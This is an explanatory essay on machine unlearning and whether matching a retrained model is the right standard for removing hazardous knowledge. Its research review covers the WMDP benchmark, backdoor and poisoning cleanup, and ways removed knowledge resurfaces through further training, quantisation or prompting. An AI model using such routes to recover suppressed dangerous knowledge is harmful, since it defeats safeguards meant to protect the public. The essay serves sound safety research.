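# Is Equivalence to Retraining the Right Target for Removing Hazardous Knowledge?

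## What does it mean for a model to be equivalent to a retrained one?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to change a trained model so that it no longer carries certain data or knowledge. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the program fits a collection of examples, called the training set. There is no record of which examples affected which weights, so a developer cannot remove an example from the model by deleting an entry.

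The forget set is the part of the training set that someone asks to have removed, such as one patient's records or one newspaper's articles, and the retained data is the rest. A retrained model is one trained from scratch on only the retained data. Most of the field judges unlearning by retraining equivalence, which requires that nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Retraining therefore yields a distribution of models.

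### Where the standard came from

The phrase "machine unlearning" goes back to 2015, when two computer scientists at Columbia University, Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, described systems that could drop a piece of data so thoroughly that "all future operations run as if the data had never existed". Privacy was one of their reasons. By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under a ruling of the European Union's highest court on the "right to be forgotten". But a link is an entry in an index, and a recommendation engine built from people's purchases has no such entries. Their other reasons had little to do with privacy. Attackers slip false examples into the training data of malware detectors, and ordinary noise spoils recommendations. (A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and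 he went on getting news about the show even after deleting the search.)

Cao and Yang already measured success by comparing the unlearned system with a retrained one. They ran both on the same test inputs and counted how often the two gave the same prediction, whether or not it was correct.

With simple learning methods, a developer can match a retrained model exactly by subtraction. Suppose a spam filter works from counts, and 50 of the 200 spam messages in its training set contain the word "prize". The filter puts the chance of finding "prize" in a spam message at 50/200, or 25%. If someone withdraws one of those 50 messages, the developer subtracts one from each count and gets 49/199, about 24.6%, exactly what a recount of the remaining messages would give. For a malware detector that took more than a day to retrain, Cao and Yang used subtraction to get the same result in less than a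 second.

Neural networks keep no such counts. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*, each update to the weights builds on all the earlier ones, so a single example affects all the training that follows. The problem became more pressing in 2018, when Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. It gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often read the article as covering models as well as databases, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that lawyers have not settled the point. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and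 that their data could no longer be used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

If a model is retrained from scratch without a record, that record cannot have affected the new weights. This is true of any kind of model, and showing it requires no theory of how neural networks store information. Bourtoule and colleagues call retraining from scratch a certificate to the data's owner that her data no longer contributes to the model. But retraining is expensive, and a company that honoured every request this way would be training its models over and over. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper procedures that produce an equivalent model, which requires a precise definition of "equivalent".

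### The definition, exact and approximate

Write D for the training set, S for the forget set and D∖S for the retained data. Write A for the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) a retrained one. An unlearning procedure U takes the original model, the forget set and the training set and returns a new model. Ginart and colleagues gave the exact definition for a single record. For a whole forget set it reads:

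U(A(D), S, D) has the same probability distribution as A(D∖S).

Unlearning must be exactly as likely as retraining to produce any given model. Retraining satisfies this trivially, as *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) notes, and the difficulty is satisfying it with less computation.

For large neural networks exact equality is rarely within reach, so most work settles for an approximate version. The most familiar one, which *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) took over from Ginart and colleagues, borrows its form from differential privacy, a guarantee about how little any one record can affect training. It has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), both small numbers. Let R be any set of models, for instance all the models that label a certain photograph "wolf". Unlearning must not land in R much more often than retraining does:

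Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Nor may it land there much less often:

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Both conditions must hold for every set R. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) describe δ as an upper bound on the probability that this limit fails. When ε and δ are both zero, the conditions reduce to the exact definition.

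Suppose that 20% of retrained models label the photograph "wolf", and that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the share of unlearned models that do so must be between 20% ÷ 1.105, or 18.1%, and 20% × 1.105, or 22.1%. Raising δ to 0.01 widens the range to between 17.2% and 23.1%. This change matters much more for rare outcomes than for common ones. If retrained models never recite a private letter and δ is 0, unlearned models may never recite it either, however large ε is. If δ is 0.01, up to one unlearned model in a hundred may recite it.

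An unlearned model's weights can be very close to a retrained model's and still reveal that an example was in the training data, so closeness is not a sufficient test of equivalence. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example affects one weight of its own. The weight is above zero if the example was in the data and exactly zero if it was not. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight from 3 to 0.001 brings it very close to its retrained value, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there. The method fails completely under the definition above, because a non-zero weight has probability 0 after retraining and probability 1 after unlearning, so the method would satisfy the definition only with a δ of 1.

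That onlooker is using membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in a model's training data, for instance by checking whether the model is more confident on it than on similar examples from elsewhere. If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no such test can do better on an unlearned model than on a retrained one, so the definition gives a person who withdraws a record a definite guarantee. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow any measure of distance between the two distributions, over weights or over behaviour, as long as the comparison is with retraining on D∖S.

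### What a model may still know after perfect unlearning

The definition compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but it doesn't specify what either should be able to do. Suppose that 40 documents in a training set mention that a town's bridge opened in 1911, and the local newspaper withdraws three of them. The retrained model's data still includes 37 documents with the date, so it will very probably give the date when asked, and the unlearned model must do the same. If 97% of retrained models answer "1911", then with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, no more than about 3.3% of unlearned models may fail to give the date. A method that removed the year from the model entirely would badly violate the standard, even though it would look like very successful forgetting, because unlearned models may not give an answer much less often than retrained models do.

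A retrained model may also reproduce a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a forget set of two circles and a star. After retraining, the model still gets the two circles right because it can generalise from the many other circles in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Retraining removes only what depended on those particular examples. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every document containing a telephone number and then retrains. The new model may still produce the number because it has learned what telephone numbers look like.

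They also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data includes no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which he happens to appear. It still generates a picture of him when prompted with "Mickey Mouse." Under retraining equivalence this is not a failure, because CommonCanvas is already a model trained without the unlicensed pictures.

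That may well be the right answer for a privacy request, since the newspaper asked for the removal of its three articles and has no claim on the year 1911. But it is a problem if the goal is to make the model unable to supply the fact at all.

### From private records to dangerous knowledge

Around 2024 that became a common purpose. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts the reasons for unlearning into two groups. Some people want to revoke access to data because it is private or under copyright. Others want to correct a model that has learned something bad, such as toxic language, stale facts or dangerous knowledge. Liu thinks this second group can do without formal guarantees, much as people already deploy models they judge safe enough. Both groups came to call their work unlearning.

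*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did the most to attach the word to dangerous knowledge. It is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and its initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version has 3,668 questions and another version has 4,157. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The questions are a proxy because the experts who wrote them wanted to avoid publishing anything hazardous. They asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, and removed whatever was sensitive or under export control. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together.

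They offered the test both as a measure of hazard and as a target for unlearning methods. They write that most earlier methods erased specific samples or facts, whereas they wanted to erase whole domains. Their method disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and keeps that activity near its original state on harmless text. The method succeeds if the model's score on the hazardous questions falls while its score on a general knowledge test stays up.

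This procedure does not involve a retrained model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still follows it, using the papers and documents that come with the benchmark as its forget set and Wikitext, a body of encyclopedia text, in place of the retained data. It then reports accuracy on the hazardous questions and on general ones. The forget set here is a sample that illustrates a subject. Nobody has asked for those particular documents to be removed, and the model may have learned the subject from thousands of others. Yoon and colleagues therefore argue that the benchmark measures whether a capability has been suppressed, not unlearning in the original sense.

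Suppression means making a model less likely to output something that its weights may still encode. Removal means taking away the effect that particular training data had on the weights. Bogen and colleagues distinguish the two because neither guarantees the other. A filter that blocks every answer about the bridge doesn't change the 40 documents' influence on the weights, and retraining without three of them leaves the answer available. Li and colleagues recommend unlearning hazardous knowledge over training a model to refuse, arguing that users who get past an unlearned model's refusals won't find the knowledge there. They supported this claim about removal by attacking their unlearned models and probing the models' internal activity, and they recovered nothing. But Yoon and colleagues cite several later studies in which a little further training, or just storing the weights at lower precision,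 brought back material that other unlearning methods had supposedly erased. A low test score alone cannot show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

One could try to fit the old standard to the new purpose by leaving more out of the comparison model's training, and Triantafillou and colleagues propose leaving out every example of the unwanted topic. As it stands, though, the same standard is used for both safety and privacy. If the aim is to prevent anyone from getting dangerous knowledge out of a model, why should developers imitate a retrained model, which may hold the same knowledge or piece it together from the remaining data? And when a person asks a company to delete her record, must the model match one that never saw it, even if the record left no detectable trace, and would matching it make her any safer?

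## What must be left out of training for a model to lack a dangerous topic?

A developer who wants to remove a dangerous topic from a model usually has only a sample of the documents that taught it. Researchers disagreed in two 2026 papers about what the resulting model should match. In April, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed comparing it with a model trained on nothing about the topic. In June, Yoon and colleagues argued that a retrained model is the right comparison only for deleting a specified dataset. They consider removing dangerous knowledge a policy matter that needs its own terms and baselines.

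### A reference model for a whole topic

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which fits a model to a finite set of examples, from learning, which means that the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. They draw the same distinction for the reverse process. "Untraining" undoes the effect of training on a given list of examples. "Unlearning" removes the whole topic or behaviour that those examples represent, including whatever the model picked up from examples not on the list.

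By this usage, the classical definition of unlearning is really a definition of untraining. Its standard is A(D∖S), a model retrained without the listed examples only, which is the record-level reference. Their Definition 4.1 leaves more out. Let B be a behaviour or concept, and let S^full contain every example in the training set D that captures it. The forget set S contains some representative examples of B, so it is part of S^full. A procedure U unlearns B if:

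U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable, in distribution, from A(D∖S^full).

The topic-level reference is A(D∖S^full), a model retrained without any example of the topic, listed or not. The unlearning procedure receives only the list S and the original training set, so it has to generalise from the listed examples to the rest of the topic. The definition does not specify how to measure closeness to this reference, but the ε and δ of the classical definition would work.

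Suppose a training set includes 5,000 documents on beekeeping, and someone has listed 50 of them for removal. The record-level reference model trains on the other 4,950, or 99% of the beekeeping documents, while the topic-level reference model trains on none of the 5,000. Both still train on cookbooks and nature writing that mention bees in passing.

| Question | Where the answer appears | Record-level reference | Topic-level reference |
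|---|---|---|---|
| How much honey did one small apiary produce last year? | Only in a listed document | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| How does one village club mark its queen bees? | Only in an unlisted document | May know | Doesn't know |
| What is a bee smoker for? | In thousands of the 5,000 documents | Knows | Probably doesn't know |
| Which insect makes honey? | In cookbooks and nature writing too | Knows | Knows |

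The topic-level reference model might also infer some beekeeping from books about insects, but its training data would contain no instructions for keeping a hive.

The same unlearned model can therefore pass by one reference and fail by the other. If the 50 documents are ordinary introductions to beekeeping, retraining without them changes very little, so a developer can match the record-level reference by barely changing the original model, but matching the topic-level reference takes a large change. The choice of reference also affects which tests make sense. A membership inference test might find no trace of the 50 documents in a model that still gives expert advice on hives, so Triantafillou and colleagues consider this test unsuitable for checking whether a dangerous behaviour is gone. The two references become the same model if someone lists all 5,000 documents.

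### Removing a topic as a policy decision

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, with the record-level reference as the standard. They argue against extending it to whole topics because an instruction to "forget X" is incomplete. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. The training data doesn't determine the scope, so somebody has to choose it. A decision about what a model should and shouldn't say is a policy, so the natural test is whether the model complies with it.

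In the beekeeping case, a magazine might withdraw the 50 articles it published. The record-level reference is then the right target, and the model should still answer questions about hives from the other 4,950 documents. If the developer wants the model to give no beekeeping advice, Yoon and colleagues would call that a different objective. The developer should then state which answers the model must withhold and test whether it withholds them.

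Existing methods differ in what they try to do. Some make particular outputs less likely. Others, like the method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, scramble the model's internal activity on certain inputs. Editing methods overwrite one fact with another, refusal training teaches the model to decline, and filters block prompts or answers without changing the weights. All of these may be useful, but none guarantees that the model will match a retrained one.

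The record-level reference can also be demanding. Suppose a developer trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model, although that company forbids this use, and later has to delete them. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them will be worse at it, so the unlearned model must be worse too, even on problems that appear nowhere in the deleted set. Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a derived capability, and a model that only refuses the original questions would fail their standard. The record-level reference is less demanding when the forget set was not the main source of a skill, because the retrained model can still learn it from other documents.

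### The replies to objections

Yoon and colleagues ask "Is a Retrained Model the Right Reference?" and give two reasons it might not be. A model that lacks the relevant documents may invent a plausible answer, such as a false figure for the apiary's honey. Or it may answer correctly from the retained data, like the retrained model that still knew the date of the bridge. They reply that neither outcome is relevant to whether the deleted data still influences the model, because deletion doesn't guarantee that the model will answer accurately or decline to answer. If the information is in data that the developer may use, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it. Whether an application should withhold the answer anyway is a separate question of policy.

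This is a good answer for a deletion request, but for dangerous knowledge it amounts to conceding the objection that a retrained model may hold exactly what the developer wants to remove. They don't say which objective is preferable. Their detailed advice on evaluation, such as naming a reference model and measuring the distance to it, is for people who claim to have deleted data, so a team that wants to remove dangerous knowledge gets little guidance on what result would be good enough.

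They also agree that it is enough for a model not to answer when the only aim is to control outputs, but not when the result has to survive further training or other changes to the model. They respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model by saying that the cost doesn't change what deletion means, and that researchers can use a stand-in, such as a copy of the model saved before the disputed data entered training, if they disclose it. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", as long as each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and baseline.

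Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with qualifiers of this kind. Some researchers already use the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but it is unclear whether these describe a method's input or its result. Every method starts from particular examples, and the model may then lose nothing, only those examples, or the whole concept. Naming a reference model specifies which result counts as success. They also argue against leaving each paper to state its own problem. Coordinating definitions across a growing field would be a lot of work, they admit, but it would make it easier to share findings and choose suitable methods and tests.

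The main disagreement is about whether a topic already has a boundary in the training data or someone has to draw one. If it already has one, the topic-level reference is a definite model, and a developer can ask how close an unlearned model comes to it. If not, deciding what belongs in S^full is a policy decision of the kind Yoon and colleagues describe.

### When the list is incomplete

Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition conceptual and accept that specifying S^full may be impossible in practice. A sample of documents doesn't determine a topic, since 50 documents about beekeeping are also about insects and farming. Researchers working with large language models often don't know what is in the training set, and the documents they want the model to forget may never have been in it.

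In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the list of data to remove is incomplete because a developer discovers after training that someone has tampered with the data, but can identify only some of the altered examples. In one experiment, they added a small white pattern to the corner of some images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that the model learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. In another, they swapped the labels on half the pictures of cats and dogs. They then varied the share of altered examples that the developer knew about from 10% to 100%.

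Retraining from scratch without the known altered images did not solve the problem, even when 80% of them had been identified. The altered images made up 1% of the training set, so 0.2% of the set was still altered. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they altered only 0.2% of the data from the start, which suggests that this small a remainder can preserve the effect. If the same held for beekeeping, a developer who found 4,000 of the 5,000 documents would not have found enough. Tampering differs from ordinary subject matter, though, and a fact that only a few documents contain might disappear much sooner.

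One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter most to the listed examples, and it removed the effect of the white pattern when the developer knew only 10% of the altered images. It also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images, and it failed completely on the swapped cats and dogs. Still, its success with the white pattern shows that a method can generalise from a short list in a way that retraining without the listed examples cannot.

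Goel and colleagues' ideal is a model retrained without any of the altered data, known or unknown, which is the topic-level reference applied to tampering. They explain that this is hard to reach when the developer has only a partial list of the altered data. When a person withdraws her own records, the developer knows exactly what to delete, and the only obstacle is the computation required. With a partial list, the developer must also infer the rest, which becomes harder as the list gets shorter and the alterations get subtler, and may be impossible in some realistic cases.

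The later paper *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also states as background that a model retrained without the known bad data is not the gold standard here, because unidentified bad data may remain. Triantafillou and colleagues report that Schoepf and colleagues began studying in 2025 how the regularity of the corruption affects a method's ability to remove all of it when given only a partial list of the bad data. Methods can fail even with a complete list. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which the forget set contained only poisoned examples, and existing methods often failed to remove their effect.

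### Near-copies in the retained data

A list of every record that a person asks to withdraw may still miss slightly altered copies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested how such copies affect unlearning. They built three image datasets in which chosen pictures, such as a handwritten 3, appeared alongside slightly altered versions. They trained a model, deleted the chosen picture but not its altered versions, and retrained from scratch. They tried to reconstruct training images from the model before and after the deletion.

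When the data contained no near-copies of the deleted picture, deletion worked as expected. A picture very like the original could be recovered before retraining, but much less of it afterwards. With near-copies in the data, the picture recovered after retraining still closely resembled the deleted one.

They found a related effect in language models, where they tested eight unlearning methods but did not retrain because it would have taken too much computation. They trained the models on question-and-answer pairs and many paraphrases of each pair, then unlearned a single pair. Most of the models then answered the paraphrased questions worse than before unlearning, but still better than before they had seen any of this material. One method damaged the model so much that it lost its basic ability to answer.

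Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining falls short of the original meaning of unlearning, which they take to be removing all of an example's influence. Under the classical definition, however, a retrained model succeeds by construction, and their altered copies are separate examples that nobody asked to delete. The experiments do show that a person who withdraws one picture may get little from the record-level reference if variations of it remain. For image models, they propose deleting every picture whose similarity to the target passes a threshold, then retraining. This moves the record-level reference towards the topic-level one, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

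### Where does a topic end?

Choosing what to leave out of training is harder for an idea than for a particular picture. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, considers a developer who wants an image generator that can't produce Spiderman. As with CommonCanvas and Mickey Mouse, deleting the copyrighted pictures the developer finds would leave others behind, such as photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. To be safe, the developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form. The new model probably wouldn't draw Spiderman, but it would also lack much that nobody wanted to remove. The developer therefore has to make "difficult, if not arbitrary" choices about what to leave out of the retrained model's data, and those choices determine how any unlearning method scores against that model.

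The 5,000 beekeeping documents raise the same problem. A manual on hive inspection clearly belongs in S^full, but it is less clear whether a study of pollination does, or a Sherlock Holmes story that mentions his retirement to keep bees. Each choice produces a different topic-level reference.

Some abilities don't come from any particular set of documents. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the ability to find where one object in a picture ends and another begins. A model may learn it from almost any photograph, so there is no natural set to leave out, and they exclude such abilities from their definition. This matters for safety because dangerous skills may draw on general reasoning as well as specialised facts, and a model trained without everything that teaches reasoning would not be a useful reference.

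Researchers can also draw the boundary around facts instead of documents. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, did this for four topics, including the 1986 accident in which the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. They wrote down 25 facts about the accident and asked about each one in several ways. Direct questions named the accident and asked for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Reverse questions gave the fact and asked which shuttle it described. Indirect questions left out the name, so the model had to work out which event they referred to. A fact counted as forgotten only if none of its questions got the model to reveal it.

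They first applied several unlearning methods to a small language model with about three billion weights, training it on direct questions alone. After unlearning with the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, the model revealed only 1 of the 25 facts in answer to direct questions, but all 25 in answer to reverse questions. It had also lost harmless knowledge about the shuttle's other history, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of the questions on that history, and the unlearned model answered none.

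Better training data helped most of the methods. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a wider range of questions that the model should still answer, the model trained with Negative Preference Optimization revealed 3 of the 25 facts, down from 24. The model trained with the method from the WMDP paper still revealed all 25.

These tests have no retrained model for comparison, because the researchers started from a model someone else had trained. Nobody knows how many of the questions a model that had never read about the accident would answer correctly. It might guess Challenger when asked which shuttle broke apart after liftoff, since there were only a few shuttles. Defining a topic by a list of questions is closer to the policy that Yoon and colleagues recommend than to either reference model, and its success depends on how well the researchers choose the questions.

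### Setting the target by the data distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, avoid naming every document by defining the target in terms of data distributions. A distribution here describes how likely each possible example is. Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted material, p₂ the distribution of the material to keep, and p the distribution of the training data after some deletions. The deletions succeed if:

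KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution describes examples from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The developer picks α and ε. The first condition makes the remaining data differ from the unwanted material by at least α, and the second keeps them within ε of the material worth keeping. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the classical definition.)

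Beyond a certain point, the two conditions conflict. Suppose one number describes each document, and the numbers for each kind of document follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the unwanted documents and 2 for the others. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres. If the developer deletes all the unwanted documents, the remaining data centre on 2, which gives an α of 2 and an ε of 0. This corresponds to the topic-level reference. If some unwanted documents remain and pull the centre down to 1.5, α falls to about 1.1 and ε rises to about 0.1, so partial deletion is worse on both counts. Pushing the centre up to 3 raises α to 4.5 but also raises ε to 0.5. Moving further from the unwanted material than the topic-level reference therefore distorts the other data.

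Allouah and colleagues then asked how much of a topic a developer has to delete. They removed varying shares of the unwanted examples, retrained small models on the rest and measured how well the models still performed on the topic. They had to delete 80% of cat pictures at random to halve a model's accuracy on cats. When they instead chose the pictures that stood out most from the other classes, they had to delete only 50%, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at around 82%. They also deleted profane comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, and the retrained model's ability to catch toxic comments of this kind barely changed until about 80% of them were gone. These shares are far larger than the 1% that a developer would remove by deleting a list of 50 documents out of 5,000.

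According to the 2026 conference version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, a topic's influence is often concentrated in a small subset of its examples. But in the first version's tests on real data, the developer had to delete 50% to 85% of the unwanted examples, even when choosing them carefully.

The approach gives developers a measurable target that doesn't depend on deleting every document on the topic. It also provides a mathematical guarantee that a model trained on the edited data must do worse on the unwanted material by at least α minus a correction. However, the correction can cancel α entirely when the unwanted questions are unusual but their answers follow the same rules as everything else, because a model can then get them right from what it learned elsewhere.

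It also doesn't remove the need for a boundary, because someone has to supply samples of p₁ and p₂. In these experiments the researchers could identify all the unwanted examples from the start, by a label or a short list of swear words. They did not test what happens when a developer has 50 documents and doesn't know where the other 4,950 are. Their measure of success was also modest. A model that recognises half as many cats as before can still recognise many, and a developer would need to remove much more than half of a model's hazardous knowledge.

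## Can a retrained model work out what was left out?

Even a model retrained without any of the 5,000 beekeeping documents might infer some beekeeping from books about insects. The main objection to using a retrained model as the target for removing dangerous knowledge starts from this possibility:

1. Retraining removes documents from the training data.
2. A capable model can combine what the remaining documents teach it.
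3. A perfectly retrained model may therefore still hold the dangerous conclusion, and an unlearned model that matches it will hold the conclusion too.

By definition, retraining removes only documents. How well a model can infer their contents by combining the remaining documents is an empirical question, and it also depends on what the developer wants to remove. A model can't work out a village club's way of marking its queen bees from general reading, because the choice is arbitrary. But anyone who knows that smoke calms bees could guess what a bee smoker is for. The objection that a retrained model could infer the missing knowledge therefore applies only to knowledge that follows from something else in the data.

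### Tigers and zebras

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the objection with six features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has all the features that define a tiger, because they also define cats and zebras. A user can recover the concept by asking about a big striped cat.

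This argument is an objection to the retrained model itself, so it also applies to any approximation of one. It holds whether retraining leaves out a whole topic or only particular records. For example, a model retrained without any document about tigers still learns about stripes from documents about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues limit the argument to cases where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, and don't extend it to privacy deletions.

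They use the word "ununlearning" for putting removed knowledge back through the prompt. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a concept or task from a description in the prompt. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed material, ununlearning succeeds when:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, in other words, the unlearned model responds to the removed material much as the original did.

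The essay has no experiments, and it doesn't separate two situations that carry different risks. In one, the model works out the missing conclusion by itself. In the other, the user supplies the missing piece. A user who can describe a tiger already knows what a tiger is, so they gain only what the model can add, for instance that the animal probably hunts, since cats do. That addition could matter a great deal if the missing definition is short and easy to find but its consequences are hard to work out, and much less if the missing piece is itself the hard part.

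A prompt can also help without containing the answer. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. When a user enters public information about her, such as her address, the model uses what it learned from the others to produce an output that reveals something about her health that the user didn't know.

The image generator CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse even though it was not trained on unlicensed pictures of him. This is weak evidence that models can infer what is missing, because CommonCanvas could have learned his appearance from the personal photographs left in its training data. The evidence would be stronger if it could draw him after training on no pictures of him at all.

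### Experiments with scattered clues

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts scattered across the training data, with none of them in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied it with the removal of dangerous knowledge in mind, testing whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints left in other documents. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sets of artificial documents, each set implying a hidden fact that no single document stated. The researchers then asked the models about the hidden fact without letting them reason step by step.

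In one task, the documents gave distances and compass directions between known cities and an unnamed one. Paris, for instance, was called "City 50337", and one document put it 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't pick a near neighbour, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that it couldn't match them to memorised figures. The task used five unnamed cities, each with about 5,000 documents, and GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions that needed a further step, such as which food is common in the city. When the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food a probability of 57%.

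The other four tasks had nothing to do with geography:

| Task | What the documents contained | What the model had to work out | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from an unnamed city to known ones | Which city it is | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Individual coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but its probabilities told a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 trained models |
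| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names | What each function does | Defined most of the simple ones, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, with no names at all | Which two of five functions they were | Poorly, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

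The coin task shows that a model can combine information from many documents. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model did worse on every task this way, and essentially failed on three. The researchers conclude that the models probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than by recalling the documents when asked, though they acknowledge that they did not try to optimize the prompts. Searching the training data may therefore not be enough to keep a fact out of a model, because the fact may end up in the weights even if no document states it.

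The models often failed. GPT-3.5 was only slightly better than the baseline at combining two functions it had learned separately, and results varied with the wording of the question and between training runs. The documents were also much more helpful than a real collection would be, with thousands of clues to each hidden fact and no irrelevant text in between. The researchers therefore thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer hidden facts where safety was at stake, since that would take much more complex reasoning.

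GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. This suggests the ability grows with scale, but a comparison of two models whose designs OpenAI hasn't fully published can't establish this. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may succeed where they failed.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, got similarly mixed results with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented three chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They trained the models on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, but never showed them an example of its behaviour. Then they gave each model a conversation in which it seemed to have been answering like one of the chatbots, and asked the model for its name.

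GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin, which required linking the German answers in the prompt to a description from its training. It struggled with the other two. It was less likely to call itself Axolotl after a conversation full of words beginning with vowels than with no conversation. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models step by step to use more of these words. GPT-4o's use of them increased more if it had previously trained on the description of Axolotl.

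Models can also miss inferences that look trivial to a person. Treutlein and colleagues cite earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models that had learned a relationship in one direction couldn't state it in the other. A retrained model may therefore miss some of what follows from its data.

### Deep unlearning

One way round this uncertainty is to ask whether the premises are still in the model, regardless of whether the model combines them. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, built a stricter standard on this idea. Let K be the set of facts that a model holds and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains all the facts in K and everything that follows from them by the rules. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, it deeply unlearns a fact k when:

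k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

Nobody should be able to deduce the fact from what the model has kept.

Their example is a fictitious family. The fact to remove is that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. The model also holds two other facts, that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. One of the rules states that if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child. Removing only the target fact fails, because the other two still imply it, so the method must also remove one of them. Either will do. (In a real family, Wyatt might be Camila's stepson. What counts as deducible depends on the rules that somebody chose.)

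A model retrained without the sentence about Camila and her child would fail this test, because it would learn the other two facts from the rest of the data, and the target fact follows from them. The same model would therefore fail under deep unlearning but pass under the record-level reference.

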